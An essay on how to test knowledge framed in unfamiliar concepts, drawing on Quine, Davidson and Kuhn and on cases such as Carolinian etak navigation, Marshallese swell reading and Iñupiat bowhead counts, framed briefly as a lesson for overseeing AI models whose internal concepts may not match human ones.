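# Checking knowledge stated in unfamiliar concepts, and what it teaches about overseeing advanced AI

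## What it takes to check knowledge stated in concepts one does not have

People often have to decide how far to rely on knowledge whose concepts do not match their own. A navigator who reaches the right island may explain how in terms that have no clear equivalent in the questioner's language, and a computer program that finds the winning move may give no explanation at all. The questioner cannot check the navigator's explanation line by line without knowing what each line claims. Rejecting everything unexplained would mean losing a lot of sound knowledge, but relying on whatever seems to work would let in nonsense too. Philosophers and anthropologists have worked on this problem for decades, mostly with human traditions in mind.

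The problem also arises in artificial intelligence. A neural network, the kind of program behind today's language models, turns an input into an answer by passing long lists of numbers through many layers of arithmetic. Engineers choose the layout of the layers and the goal of the training, but not what the numbers stand for. Training adjusts billions of settings to improve the outputs, and the network ends up with whatever distinctions help, whether or not people have words for them. Some of these distinctions match familiar concepts, but others may not. A language model can describe itself in plain English, but training it to report honestly what it internally represents is a separate, hard problem.

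### Two kinds of test, two kinds of error

An *ontology* here is the set of things, kinds and distinctions that a person, a tradition or a model uses to sort the world. A cook's ontology differs slightly from a botanist's. Both recognise tomatoes, but the cook groups them with vegetables and the botanist with fruits.

An *outcome test* checks whether acting on some knowledge brings the promised result. A baker who says that dough is ready when it "wakes up" may mean something a chemist couldn't write down, but anyone can bake the loaf and see whether it rises. The test works without a translation of the baker's phrase, but someone has to recognise when the dough has woken up, and at first only the baker can.

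A *translation test* checks whether someone has correctly rendered a statement from one ontology in another. A traveller with a nut allergy who carries a warning card in Thai can ask a second Thai speaker what the card means in English. If the answer is "I cannot eat nuts", the translation is probably right. The test does not check whether the traveller really has the allergy.

*False dismissal* means rejecting a claim or practice that is sound. For example, a driver tells a mechanic that the car "sulks" in wet weather, and the mechanic laughs it off and misses a cracked ignition cable that leaks current when damp. *False endorsement* means accepting a claim or practice that is unsound, or accepting more of it than the evidence supports. Most colds clear up on their own, so a person who takes a useless tonic for one will usually conclude that it worked. Even if the tonic really did soothe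 sore throats, it would be false endorsement to trust its seller's advice about chest pain for that reason.

A much larger false dismissal took place in Bali in the 1970s. Ludwig and Poliseli (2018) describe it in *Relating traditional and academic ecological knowledge*, drawing on the anthropologist Stephen Lansing's fieldwork. Balinese rice farmers set their planting and irrigation dates through ceremonies at water temples. The planners of the Green Revolution, a campaign to raise yields with new crop varieties and chemicals, overrode the temples' schedules and had farmers replant straight after every harvest. Water ran short and pests spread. The new rice variety IR-8 fell to an insect, its replacement IR-36 to a virus, and the next variety to a fungus.

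Lansing later built a computer model of 172 farmers' associations along two rivers. In the model, the associations all ran out of water at once if they followed a single schedule, and pest damage peaked if each followed its own, because the pests could always move to another ripe field. The temples' actual arrangement, 14 groups whose members planted together, best balanced the risk of water shortage against the risk of pests.

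### The linguist and the rabbit

The Balinese schedule could pass an outcome test without anyone translating the ceremonies. But people eventually want to know what a practitioner is claiming, if only to guess where the practice will stop working. In 1960 the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine asked how much translation can establish in the hardest case. He imagined a linguist, with no interpreter, among people whose language no outsider has learned, and called the task *radical translation*.

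A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a guess. Waiting to hear the word again is a poor test, since "gavagai" might mean "animal" or "white" and people could still say it when they see a few rabbits in a row. So the linguist has to ask "Gavagai?" in many situations, with and without rabbits, and note whether people agree. To do that, the linguist must first work out which of their words means "yes". Quine's method was to repeat people's own remarks back to them and see which word they reply with. After enough questioning, the linguist can be fairly confident that people agree to "Gavagai?" in just the situations where an English speaker would agree to "Rabbit?". This is an ordinary empirical claim, and further questioning could show it to be wrong.

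The linguist still does not know what "gavagai" refers to. It might be rabbits, undetached parts of rabbits, or brief stages in the life of a rabbit. Wherever one of these is present, the others are too, so pointing cannot distinguish them. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first need a translation of "the same", and the local phrase might instead mean "is a stage of the same animal as". People's answers would fit rabbits on the first translation and rabbit stages on the second. Quine argued that, with enough compensating changes elsewhere, two translation manuals could fit everything that anyone says or would say and still contradict each other.

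Quine concluded that, beyond the sentences people tie directly to what they perceive, there is no fact about which manual is right. He offered no worked-out pair of rival manuals to support this strong claim, since making one would mean translating a whole language twice. For practical purposes, we need only the weaker point that a smooth translation is poor evidence of a correct one. Once the linguist has settled on translations for the little words, the rest of the language will make sense under either manual, and the linguist will never meet a mishap that shows which one is wrong.

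The argument also indicates where the ground is firmer. The closer a sentence stays to something both parties can observe, the less its translations can diverge. "Rabbit!" is nearly safe. Quine's example from the other extreme was "Neutrinos lack mass", which connects with observation only through a great deal of other physics. (Physicists have since found that neutrinos do have a little.)

### Charity and its price

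With so little to go on, the linguist must assume that the speakers are mostly right, Davidson (1974) argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*. What people say depends on both what they believe and what their words mean, and an observer hears only what they say. In Davidson's example, a ketch sails by and a companion admires the handsome "yawl". Both boats have two masts, but the smaller one is in a different position on each. The companion may have misjudged the mast's position, but if he has good eyes and a clear view, he more likely uses "yawl" for what other people call a ketch. The listener therefore adjusts the translation instead of attributing an unreasonable belief to him.

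Davidson thought that an interpreter of a wholly unknown language has to begin by pairing the speakers' sentences with conditions that hold when the speakers accept them, allowing for error where something explains how they went wrong. Philosophers call this the *principle of charity*. He considered it necessary because an interpreter who has not yet found broad agreement has no basis for calling any particular sentence a mistake. He also argued that the idea of a language nobody could translate at all makes no sense, and that local failures of translation make sense only where translation mostly succeeds.

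The interpreter can judge which conditions hold only "in our own opinion", as Davidson put it. If the speakers know something that the interpreter has wrong, an interpreter who follows the principle of charity will tend to read their words as agreeing with the mistake, and so won't learn what they know.

A charitable translation can also make a false belief look true. Europeans long blamed marsh fevers on bad air, which is where the word "malaria" comes from. A generous translator might render "bad air" as "air with mosquitoes in it", which would make the old belief true. But a person who acted on that belief might fight the smell with perfume and leave the mosquitoes alone, so the translation would be a false endorsement. An outcome test can catch this error. Mosquito nets let air through but keep insects out, so if people who sleep under them catch fewer fevers, the air was not the cause.

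Davidson accepted that no evidence can force a choice between saying that other people hold different beliefs and saying that they have different concepts. This is awkward for anyone deciding whether to rely on those people, because a mistaken belief is a reason for distrust but an unfamiliar concept is not.

### Learning a language that resists translation

As a graduate student in the 1940s, Thomas Kuhn, a physicist who became a historian of science, kept finding passages in Aristotle's physics that looked absurd, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*. They stopped looking absurd once he saw that the Greek word usually translated as "motion" also covered growth, decay and other kinds of change. In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, Kuhn wrote that readers who find nonsense in an old scientific text tend to blame the author's ignorance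 or superstition. They are occasionally right, but more often they have read modern meanings into the author's words.

Quine thought that many translations fit equally well, but Kuhn thought that some groups of words often have no exact translation. He called such vocabularies *incommensurable*, meaning that they have no common measure. He also held that people can, with effort, come to understand anything said in another language by learning that language.

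Kuhn (1990), in *The Road Since Structure*, borrowed the example "The cat sat on the mat" from the linguist John Lyons. French divides floor coverings differently, among *tapis*, *paillasson* and *carpette*. A French speaker can find a true sentence for any particular cat on a mat, but no single French sentence fits all and only the situations that the English one fits. French speakers still learn to use the word "mat".

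Adding the foreign word to one's own vocabulary does not quite solve the problem. Kuhn pointed out that the kinds within one vocabulary do not normally overlap unless one includes the other. Nothing is both a dog and a cat, for example. Ptolemy's followers counted the sun as a planet but not the earth, while Copernicus's followers counted the earth as a planet but not the sun. A person who mixed the two usages would soon talk nonsense. So the learner becomes bilingual and has to remember which vocabulary is in use.

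People learn unfamiliar concepts more from examples than from definitions. Kuhn described how physics students learn "force" and "mass" together, from stretched springs, moving bodies and laws that contain both words. Students also have to unlearn the idea that a force acts on a thrown stone but not on a falling one, since in Newtonian physics a force acts on both.

Philosophers disagree about whether Kuhn's distinction between interpreting and translating holds up. *In Defence of Untranslatability* identifies two objections to untranslatable languages that assume understanding requires translation, which Kuhn denied. Rivera-Novoa, in *Inconmensurabilidad, intraducibilidad e intensionalidad*, argues that Kuhn's sharp separation of interpreting from translating rests on a methodological error and that Davidson's case against him still stands.

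Kuhn's practical point holds either way, since historians do learn to read Aristotle. But people who have learned a theory's concepts cannot pass on their understanding to those who have not, so everyone else has to take their word for it. Understanding a theory also does not show that it is true. A historian can master Ptolemy's astronomy and still know that the sun does not go round the earth.

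### Ontologies that partly overlap

Few real cases are as extreme as Quine's, and in most, some categories match, some match in part and some have no counterpart. The philosopher David Ludwig, in *Overlapping Ontologies and Indigenous Knowledge*, explains the matches by *property clusters*, sets of features that tend to occur together in nature. The Tzeltal Maya of southern Mexico and zoologists both recognise jaguars, because jaguars share bones, fur patterns and hunting habits that set them apart from other animals. A Maya hunter may know the smell of a jaguar's droppings, and a zoologist may know its genes. Since both are talking about the same animal, each can check what the other says, and together they know more. In Nunavut, in northern Canada, Inuit knowledge of where eider ducks spend the winter helped biologists document a 75% fall in the duck population that they would otherwise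 have missed.

The Tzeltal also recognise a kind of mushroom, *tsa' wakax*, with no counterpart in scientific classification. It is usually small, brownish and inedible, with gills and a thin stalk, and it grows on grassland between June and October. In the highlands of Chiapas these features occur together often enough that people can infer some from others, for instance that a thin-stalked mushroom growing on grassland in October is probably inedible. Ludwig sees little reason to expect the pattern to hold in the Appalachian Mountains. Someone who tested the category there would unfairly dismiss it, even though it is reliable in Chiapas, and a forager who relied on it there might be harmed.

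Other local categories partly match scientific ones. Ludwig and El-Hani, in *Philosophy of Ethnobiology*, describe two fishing villages in Bahia, Brazil, where people distinguish small sandpipers from large ones. Zoologists count at least eleven species among these birds. Each of the villagers' two kinds includes both true sandpipers and plovers, which zoologists place in separate families, so dividing the birds by size groups them differently than dividing them by descent.

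How hard a claim is to test depends on the kind of category it uses. The same villagers believe that a local hawk calls when the tide turns, and they take the call as a sign that they will soon need to collect their catch. Anyone with a notebook and a tide table could check this, because villagers and ornithologists agree about which bird it is. Ludwig and El-Hani suggest that the hawks may be calling their mates to hunt crabs, but the call can be a good predictor of the tide even if this guess is wrong.

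Checking a claim that small sandpipers were becoming scarce would take more care, because a biologist would have to add up counts of several species, and a count of only one could mislead. To test a claim about *tsa' wakax*, the biologist would need someone who knows the category to pick out the mushrooms, so the people whose knowledge is in question would carry out part of the test.

Delehanty (2018), in *Challenges in Integrating Western Science and Indigenous Knowledge(s)*, says that two bodies of knowledge are easier to combine the more they overlap, and that it is often unclear how to proceed where one relies on properties the other does not recognise. Success inside the overlap is some evidence about what lies outside it. Villagers who are right about the hawk are presumably careful observers of other birds too, but it would be rash to infer much more than that. The choice of what to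 check can also be lopsided, since scientists usually set the tests, and critics complain that they keep only the knowledge they find useful.

For each case, we can therefore ask what people tested, what the test left out, and which error they made or avoided. In Bali, the failed harvests and Lansing's model tested a planting schedule. They did not test the religious ideas behind it, or whether farmers would have kept to it without the ceremonies. The planners' error was a false dismissal. Taking the model as support for the temples' theology would be a false endorsement.

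## Micronesian navigation: a working system that outsiders misdescribed

A sailor looking for an island finds out within days or weeks whether the method worked, while a planting schedule takes several harvests to judge. The Caroline Islands are in Micronesia, in the western Pacific, and many of them are low coral atolls that sailors can't see from more than ten or twelve miles away. On a few of these atolls, navigators still learn to guide canoes across the open sea by methods that need no chart or instrument on board. Outsiders doubted that these methods could work over long distances. They also recorded many details incorrectly, and some of those mistakes have been harder to clear up than the doubts.

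### Stars that stay put and islands that move

A given star rises at the same point on the horizon every night. Carolinian navigators divide the horizon into 32 directions and name them after stars, mostly by where the stars rise and set. Altair rising gives east, Polaris gives north, and five positions of the Southern Cross cover the south. In *Nautical Cartography and Traditional Navigation in Oceania*, the anthropologist Ben Finney (1998) describes how teachers lay out this *star compass* on a mat with lumps of coral and put a small coconut-leaf canoe in the middle. Students then memorise, island by island, what lies under each star. Together, two navigators who had shared a teacher knew the lists for eighteen islands.

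To set a course, navigators point the canoe towards the star under which the destination lies, and allow for current and sideways drift. They use *etak* to keep track of how far they have come. Before leaving, a navigator chooses a reference island off to one side of the route, usually too far away to see during the passage. The navigator then treats the canoe as still. The destination comes towards it, the home island drops away behind, and the reference island slides backwards below the horizon, from under one star point to under the next. Each move from one star point to the next is one etak. When the reference island reaches the last star in the series memorised for the passage, the destination should be in sight or nearly in sight.

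Navigators do not believe that islands really move. Finney compares their way of talking with that of modern sailors, who speak of stars rising but know that the earth turns. It is also a natural way to see things from a canoe. The stars are so far away that a short passage hardly changes where they rise. The canoe and the star points therefore keep the same arrangement, and only the islands seem to move.

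Suppose a canoe sails 120 miles due north, and its reference island lies 60 miles west of the route's midpoint. At the start, the island is 60 miles ahead and 60 miles to the left, or 45 degrees forward of the beam (the direction at right angles to the course). After 30 miles, the island is 30 miles ahead and still 60 miles to the left, so it is now arctan(30/60), or 26.6 degrees, forward of the beam.

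| Miles sailed | Island ahead or behind | Angle from the beam |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 miles ahead | 45° forward |
| 30 | 30 miles ahead | 26.6° forward |
| 60 | level | 0° |
| 90 | 30 miles behind | 26.6° aft |
| 120 | 60 miles behind | 45° aft |

A chart-reader gets these numbers by treating the island as fixed and the canoe as moving. The island is 60 miles along the route, so once the canoe has sailed *s* miles, the island is 60 − *s* miles ahead. A Carolinian navigator instead treats the canoe as fixed. The island starts 60 miles ahead and moves back *s* miles, so it is again 60 − *s* miles ahead. Both methods give an angle from the beam of arctan((60 − *s*)/60) throughout the passage, because a bearing depends only on where the island is relative to the canoe.

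Etak is a way to picture the canoe's progress, not to measure it. The island in the example is always at least 60 miles away, so nobody on board can check where it is. Navigators judge the canoe's speed by watching and listening to the water along the hull, then convert speed and time into movement of the imagined island rather than miles. If they misjudge a current, the imagined island will be in the wrong place. But the picture always includes the direction of land, so a crew that has to run for shelter three-quarters of the way along already knows which star to steer for. On the passages of four to five hundred miles between the Carolines and the Mariana Islands to the north, no real island is in a suitable place for the whole route. Navigators use imaginary "ghost islands" there, which work just as well for the geometry but cannot provide shelter.

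### Sharp's three hundred miles

In 1956 the New Zealand historian Andrew Sharp argued that people had reached the remote islands of the Pacific by accident. He revised the argument in a second book, *Ancient Voyagers in Polynesia* (1963). He reasoned that navigators without instruments depend on *dead reckoning*, working out a position from direction, speed and time. A star shows which way the canoe is pointing, but not how far a current has pushed it sideways, and out of sight of land the crew cannot notice or correct this drift. Sharp concluded that nobody could make planned return voyages between islands more than about 300 miles apart. Crews caught in storms, and exiles with nothing to lose, might still arrive by luck, but they would then have been marooned, according to a summary of his view in the Polynesian Voyaging Society's *PVS Newsletter* (1975).

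Sharp had evidence for this. In 1777 Captain Cook's Tahitian interpreter met three of his countrymen on Atiu, more than 600 miles from home. A gale had carried their canoe there. In 1696 a canoe that had lost its way between two of the Caroline Islands reached the Philippines after seventy days and 1,000 miles, and nobody aboard knew where they were. Sharp also pointed to Madeira, an Atlantic island only 330 miles from Africa. People had sailed from the nearby coasts since ancient times, yet the island was empty when a storm blew a Portuguese ship there in 1418.

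He did accept that Carolinians had made direct passages of up to 360 miles in seas with islands all around. He also had support from Thomas Gladwin, an American anthropologist who later wrote the best-known book on Carolinian navigation. Gladwin had concluded independently that navigators could not detect or correct errors in their reckoning.

David Lewis, a doctor and small-boat sailor who had spent part of his childhood in the Cook Islands, went to sea with the people whose skill was in question. In *We, the Navigators* (1972) he described a 13,000-mile research voyage around the western Pacific in 1968 and 1969. For 1,680 of those miles he sailed the open sea without instruments, instructed by island navigators such as Hipour of Puluwat, in the Carolines. They never missed a landfall. This was good evidence that the methods worked when living navigators used them. But the 1,680 miles covered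 several passages, and the navigators already knew where the islands were.

The larger test came in 1976, when Finney, Lewis and others sailed *Hokule'a*, a reconstructed Polynesian voyaging canoe, more than 2,250 nautical miles from Hawaii to Tahiti. Their navigator was Mau Piailug, from Satawal in the Carolines. He had never sailed in those waters, and the passage was five times longer than any he had made. Before they left, the organisers showed him charts of the eastern Pacific and talked through the winds and currents with him. At sea he used the Marquesas Islands, about 400 miles east of the route, as his etak reference. After thirty days he told the crew that they would soon see the Tuamotu atolls, and that night they made landfall on one of them, less than a day's sail from Tahiti.

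This disproved Sharp's limit, and so did voyages in Micronesia. In the 1970s Caroline Islanders revived the old passage to the Marianas, across more than 400 miles of open sea.

Sharp was partly right, however. On another *Hokule'a* voyage to Tahiti, in 1980, satellites tracked the canoe and the currents so that researchers could later compare its path with the reckoning of its navigator, Nainoa Thompson, a young Hawaiian whom Piailug had coached. Near the equator, a current carried the canoe 90 miles west without Thompson noticing, as Sharp would have predicted. Further south he overestimated another current, and this second mistake cancelled the first.

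One lucky cancellation proves little, but random errors tend to partly cancel, which makes long passages less hopeless than Sharp thought. If a navigator is off by ten miles every day in the same direction, the error after 25 days is 250 miles. If the direction varies at random, the typical error is about 50 miles, because the total of independent errors grows with the square root of their number. The target is also wider than the island itself. Terns and noddies sleep ashore and fish up to about 40 miles out, so a crew that knows the birds can detect an atoll long before its palm trees come into view. Most Pacific islands also belong to groups, so Piailug had to reach the Tuamotu chain rather than a single isolated island.

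None of this shows how people first found the islands. Before the famous trial voyages took place, Sharp had objected to such voyages in *Polynesian Navigation and Logic*, a reply to a 1964 article by Lewis. He wrote that a crew setting out for a known island cannot reproduce the situation of people who did not know the island existed. The *Hokule'a* organisers agreed. They described their voyage as a test of travel between places already settled, which is why they felt free to show Piailug the charts.

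Sharp's objection is weaker for the journey home. Whether or not they had found land, explorers would know which stars passed directly over their own island and could use them to tell when they had reached its latitude. Lewis and Finney tried this method aboard *Hokule'a* and could judge their latitude to within about half a degree, or 30 nautical miles. Explorers would still be unsure how far east or west they were, and the evidence that Polynesians once used the method is fragmentary. The navigator in 1976 was Micronesian, so his success shows what one surviving tradition could do in Polynesian waters, but is only indirect evidence of what Polynesians did there centuries earlier.

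Popular Science's *On board the canoe that proved ancient Polynesians could cross the Pacific* correctly describes the voyage as proof that they could make the crossing. Sharp's claim that they could not was a false dismissal. It would be a false endorsement to say the voyage also proved that they settled the islands deliberately, although they may well have done so.

### What the navigator has in mind

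Piailug's landfall did not show how he thought about the passage. Many researchers assumed that a navigator does roughly what a Western one does, which is to measure distance and mark a position on a map. An etak would then be a unit of length, but etak vary too much in length to make a sensible unit. In the example above, with star points evenly spaced at 11.25 degrees, the eight etak would be about 20, 15, 13, 12, 12, 13, 15 and 20 miles long.

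Outsiders' drawings also caused confusion. Gladwin and others drew etak from above, with the islands fixed and the canoe moving past them. Readers of such a drawing will wonder how the navigator knows when the unseen island has passed from one star to the next, but they can't find the answer in the drawing. An influential 1953 study plotted the points of the star compass unevenly, according to where the stars actually rise, while researchers who watched navigators teach found the points evenly spaced. The stars probably give the directions their names without fixing them exactly.

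Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive anthropologist trained in Western navigation, went back to a German report of 1911, which stressed that the navigators picture the horizon as a straight line, not as part of a circle. If that line runs parallel to the course, the reference island moves along it in exact proportion to the canoe's progress. In the example, the angle to the island changes by 18.4 degrees in the first quarter of the passage and 26.6 in the second, but the island moves back along the line by the same 30 miles each time. A navigator who pictures the line doesn't need trigonometry or distances in miles, because the canoe is halfway through its passage when the island is halfway along its track.

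On this account, etak is a complete model of the voyage as it would look from the deck. Navigators can also picture the islands from above, though they don't use that view for reckoning at sea. They drew maps for European visitors who asked, and Carolinian legend traces their art to a chief's daughter who saw all the islands from the top of a magic coconut tree.

In *Sailing the open ocean without instruments*, Hutchins says he believes he found an adequate account but cannot be sure, because he was never able to sail with these navigators. Even sailing with them might not have been enough, since more than one account may fit what people do, as with Quine's rabbit.

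### The Big Bird

Gladwin called his 1970 book about Puluwat *East Is a Big Bird*. The title comes from Altair, the star that marks east, whose name he translated as "Big Bird". Lewis, Finney and others repeated the translation, but Holton, Hachibmai and colleagues (2015) showed in *East is Not a 'Big Bird'* that it was wrong.

Ali Haleyalur, a navigator from the atoll of Lamotrek, co-wrote the paper. In March 2015 he was showing his co-authors the stars from Yap, in the western Carolines, and pointed out a large constellation called Mannap, which does mean "big bird". Its head is Sirius. Someone asked why people also called Mailap, the star Altair, the big bird. Haleyalur said he had always wondered that himself. He had asked several outside researchers over the years and had never got a satisfactory answer.

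Nobody looking at the sky would mix the two up. Sirius rises about 13 hours before Altair, and well to the south of it. On 9 March, Mannap was already high above Yap at sunset, and Mailap did not rise until about four in the morning.

The mistake probably arose from language. Gladwin spent two and a half months on Puluwat in 1967 and worked in Chuukese, a related language that he had not spoken for twenty years. It was a second language for the islanders too. Puluwatese distinguishes *l* from *n*, but Chuukese has merged them, so in Chuukese Altair is *Máánap* and "big bird" is *mannap*. Gladwin printed only English equivalents and left the Puluwatese words to a colleague's dictionary, so his readers could not easily spot the slip. Two other scholars confused similar names in 1975. When they noticed that the stars did not fit, they inferred that the Big Bird must have moved to another part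 of the sky.

Checking whether canoes arrive could never have exposed the error, because navigators can steer by Altair whatever an English book says its name means. Readers also trusted Gladwin on this point because the rest of his description was careful. Holton and colleagues exposed the error by asking speakers how to say "big bird", and *mailap* was not among the answers. The ending *-lap* means "big" or "main", but the meaning of *mai* is still unknown. The best clue so far is that *mailap* is also a word for the middle of the abdomen, and Altair's path divides the sky in half.

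An attractive translation can easily stay in use after it has been corrected. In *The Island That Moves*, a sympathetic account of etak from March 2026, the blogger that-cosmo-guy (2026) wrote that Carolinian navigators call Altair "the Big Bird".

### Sea marks that nobody can find

Smithsonian anthropologist Saul Riesenberg was on Puluwat with Gladwin in 1967. His paper *The Organisation of Navigational Knowledge on Puluwat* (1972) describes the hundreds or perhaps thousands of named places that a navigator there knows. They include islands, reefs and sandbanks, as well as a two-headed whale, a frigate bird with a plover circling it, and a man in a canoe made of ferns. Each has a fixed place in the sea, and navigators learn the star courses that lead to it.

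Riesenberg tried to check some of the unknown places. When navigators often mentioned a place and gave courses to it from several islands he could identify, he and a student drew the courses on a chart to see where they crossed. A crossing on a reef or bank would have meant the place was probably real. The crossings generally matched known seabed features poorly. Riesenberg noted that the charts of the area were surprisingly bad, which might explain part of the mismatch, but his informants also disagreed about many of the details.

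Riesenberg thought that much of this lore helped people to remember. Ten of the eleven systems he recorded use a story or an image. In one, a parrotfish hides in a hole in Puluwat's reef. When someone pokes a stick in, it flees to a hole at another island, and then another, until it comes home and the navigator catches it. The student has to name the star for each leg of the chase. The islanders agreed with Riesenberg that such images helped them to learn courses. An invented whale can also help people remember, by filling a gap in the list when no island lies under a particular star.

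Other researchers report that navigators use sea marks as a last resort when they are lost. An islander told Riesenberg about sailing home from Truk with his uncle. About halfway, they met a swordfish that belonged to one of the memorised patterns, and the uncle said that the stones were now in line, meaning that he had the whole pattern in his mind.

Someone who marked each item true or false as a statement about the ocean would give these navigators a poor score and might dismiss a system that gets canoes home. The memory reading avoids this, but it has a problem familiar from Davidson's principle of charity. It turns a claim that looks false into a harmless one, which is not how the navigators put it. They insisted that the creatures were real, so firmly that Riesenberg looked for reasons not to reject the idea completely. The evidence shows at most that the marks are useful for learning,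 so a sailor should not count on finding the whale.

### Feeling for land in the Marshall Islands

East of the Carolines, navigators in the Marshall Islands relied less on the stars and more on how islands disturb the ocean's long swells. They taught these patterns with "stick charts", lattices of sticks that mainly modelled swells and that navigators studied on land. Outsiders mistook them for sea charts that sailors carried on voyages, or thought they showed currents.

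In 1992 a Marshallese crew took a canoe 140 miles from Aitutaki to Rarotonga in the Cook Islands, far from their home waters. Their navigator, in his early seventies, kept course through a cloudy, squally night using the swells that the two islands had disturbed. The skill could therefore pass a test based on outcomes. In *Wave Navigation in the Marshall Islands*, Genz and colleagues (2009) went further and compared the navigators' own concepts with measurements. Captain Korent Joel, one of the last traditional navigators, had asked for help in reviving the art and co-wrote the paper.

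One of the navigators' concepts matched the physical evidence very well. Marshallese navigators say that the easterly swell divides around an island and crosses itself on the far side, and they call the confused water there *nit in kōt*, after a bird cage. A satellite photograph of Mejit Island showed the crossing swells, and so did a computer model of a typical easterly swell meeting the island. In the model, the pattern stretched for tens of kilometres. The researchers had found no pattern that long described in the oceanographic literature.

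A second concept, reflected swell, made physical sense. Navigators say swells bounce back from the windward side of an island and can tip a boat towards land. Captain Joel identified one of these waves about 40 kilometres from Arno atoll, and the whole crew felt the stern lift, but the researchers' floating wave buoy recorded no reflected swell. The reflection may have been too weak or intermittent for the buoy to detect, or the buoy may not have been out long enough.

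Differences in terminology could explain part of the remaining mismatch. Navigators describe swells from north, south, east and west, while a wave record for the region shows one dominant swell, from the east. A swell from the northeast could count as either "north" or "east". When an island bends an easterly swell so that it travels north, Marshallese speakers name it for its current direction and call it a north swell, while an oceanographer would name it for its origin and call it a refracted east swell.

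The researchers still could not match the *dilep*, or "backbone", to a physical wave pattern. Navigators describe it as a straight line of waves between two islands, formed where opposing swells meet in a series of knots. Keeping a canoe on it is their highest skill. On a 100-kilometre trip from Majuro to Aur, Captain Joel followed the knots northwards and described a rocking motion from east and west swells, but the buoy detected only the east swell. Opposing swells occur for just a few months of the year. Even then, the researchers estimated, the bent crests would cross only within a few hundred metres of the shore, where a sailor can already see land.

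Genz and colleagues suggest that the dilep might be a conceptual device rather than a physical feature of the water. A navigator could set off in the right direction and then hold the canoe at a constant angle to the swells, using the dilep to think about the route. The navigators reject this, saying that following the dilep is different from steering by an angle. There were too few buoy tests to show that the navigators are wrong, and people who have spent their lives feeling swells through a hull may detect some that a buoy cannot.

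Scientists returned to the question on another voyage to Aur in 2015. According to *Scientists intrigued by Marshallese navigation*, published by WAM, the canoe organisation Captain Joel had worked with, the interpreters struggled to find Marshallese words for the scientific descriptions of waves, and a key part of the task was finding a good English translation of "dilep". Research was still going on a decade later, when UH Hilo (2025), the University of Hawaii campus where Genz teaches, reported on a project whose researchers also hope to learn from the navigators about disorientation in people with Alzheimer's disease.

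Captain Joel made his most impressive landfall without the dilep, so it does not help settle the matter. On a passage of about 200 kilometres, a storm replaced the usual easterly swell with a strong one from the west, and he could not find the dilep at all. He worked out that the crossing pattern would now form on the eastern side of the island ahead, and felt it about 30 kilometres from land. The satellite image and the wave model support the concept of the crossing pattern, but nobody has been able to find a match for the dilep.

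## Counting bowhead whales in Alaska: hunters' knowledge that the first surveys missed

Underwater microphones in northern Alaska detected what local hunters had described, unlike the wave buoy that failed to detect the Marshallese dilep. Bowheads are large Arctic whales that the Iñupiat, the Indigenous people of Alaska's north coast, have hunted for food for over a thousand years. Each spring the whales swim past the town of Utqiaġvik, formerly Barrow, along *leads*, long cracks of open water in the sea ice. In the 1970s government scientists counted them from the edge of the ice and found alarmingly few. The hunters replied that many more were passing under the ice and far offshore, where nobody on the ice edge could see them.

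### The 1977 ban

Commercial whalers killed more than 19,000 bowheads in these waters between 1848 and 1915. Fewer than 3,000 were left when the whalers stopped, according to NOAA Fisheries' *2023 SAR Bowhead Whale Western Arctic Stock* (2024). The International Whaling Commission (IWC), through which governments regulate whaling, later protected bowheads from commercial hunting but let Alaska's Native villages keep hunting them for food.

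That hunt grew in the 1970s. Tillman reports in *A Scientific Perspective of the Bowhead Whale Problem* that hunters landed about 10 whales a year between 1945 and 1969 and about 30 a year between 1970 and 1977. In 1977 they landed 29 and struck another 82 that got away, and nobody knew how many of those died.

Observers at Point Barrow counted 352 whales in 1976 and 327 in 1977. Allowing for the hours when nobody could keep watch raised these numbers to 762 and 715. The scientists did not consider these figures complete, because some whales might have swum past submerged, used leads further out, or passed before or after the survey. The IWC's Scientific Committee therefore settled on a range of 600 to 2,000, with a best estimate of 1,300, although later accounts usually say that scientists put the population at fewer than 1,000. By the estimates then available, 1,300 was only 7 to 11% of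 the population before commercial whaling. The committee advised that all hunting should stop, and in June 1977 the IWC banned it.

The ban did not last. In December the United States proposed a limited hunt under a plan it had drawn up with the hunters' participation. The IWC allowed the villages to land 12 whales or strike 18 in 1978, whichever came first.

### An assumption that the count could not correct

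Harry Brower Sr., a whaling captain in Barrow, had worked as a carpenter at the Naval Arctic Research Laboratory there and helped visiting scientists for more than thirty years, according to Project Jukebox, an oral history archive. Thomas Albert, who worked for the North Slope Borough Department of Wildlife Management, wrote an essay in 2001 about Brower's influence on its whale research. The department's *Bowhead Migration Under the Ice* quotes Brower from that essay: "There are a lot of bowheads out there that the scientists aren't counting." Brower said that many were out in the ice and that the poor counts had contributed to unfair quotas on the hunters.

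The scientists had already allowed for some unseen whales, but they were badly wrong about what whales did when the lead closed, meaning that ice covered all the water near the observers. *Observations on the Ice-Breaking and Ice Navigation Behavior of Migrating Bowhead Whales* (George, Clark and colleagues, 1989) explains that the population estimates from 1977 to 1984 assumed that whales then had nowhere to breathe and so stopped migrating past Barrow.

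Suppose observers see ten whales a day, and then fog hides the water for four days. They will assume that about forty whales went by in the fog. If the lead freezes over for four days instead, they will assume that none did. Watching for longer would have made the estimate more precise but would not have revealed the mistake, because an observer beside a closed lead sees no whales, as the assumption predicts. The hunters identified the faulty assumption, and the scientists could tell from their claim where to look.

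The hunters stood to benefit from a high count, and Tillman suspected that some had under-reported the whales they struck and lost. But their claim about the ice could be tested without relying on anyone's honesty. It also needed very little translation, since hunters and biologists agreed on which animal was a bowhead (*aġviq* in Iñupiaq).

### Listening under the ice

The wildlife department took over the census in 1982, and two years later the researchers added hydrophones (underwater microphones). Bowheads call often as they migrate. Sound travels about 1.4 kilometres a second in cold seawater, so if a call reaches one hydrophone half a second before another, the whale is about 700 metres closer to the first. That places the whale somewhere along a curve. A third hydrophone gives a second curve, and the whale is where the two cross.

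In May 1984 ice closed the lead for four days, and the hydrophones recorded 8,958 calls. The researchers analysed 31 hours of the recordings and found that at least 139 whales had passed, while observers had seen three.

The researchers got a fuller test the following spring. Over four days from 28 April 1985, new ice covered nearly all the water near the observers. By combining sightings with the positions of 1,422 calls, statisticians estimated that 665 whales had passed, of which observers saw 117. Some of the others were under the ice, and some were too far away to see.

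George and colleagues had several reasons to think that most of those calls came from many passing whales, not from a few noisy ones circling under the ice. A computer program joined the calls into possible swimming tracks, and it could link the most calls when the assumed direction matched that of the whales seen in open water. Some whales sang almost continuously, so the researchers could follow them without the program, and these whales were also travelling in that direction. The day after the four-day period ended, observers in an aircraft found groups of migrating whales between 114 and 208 kilometres further along the route.

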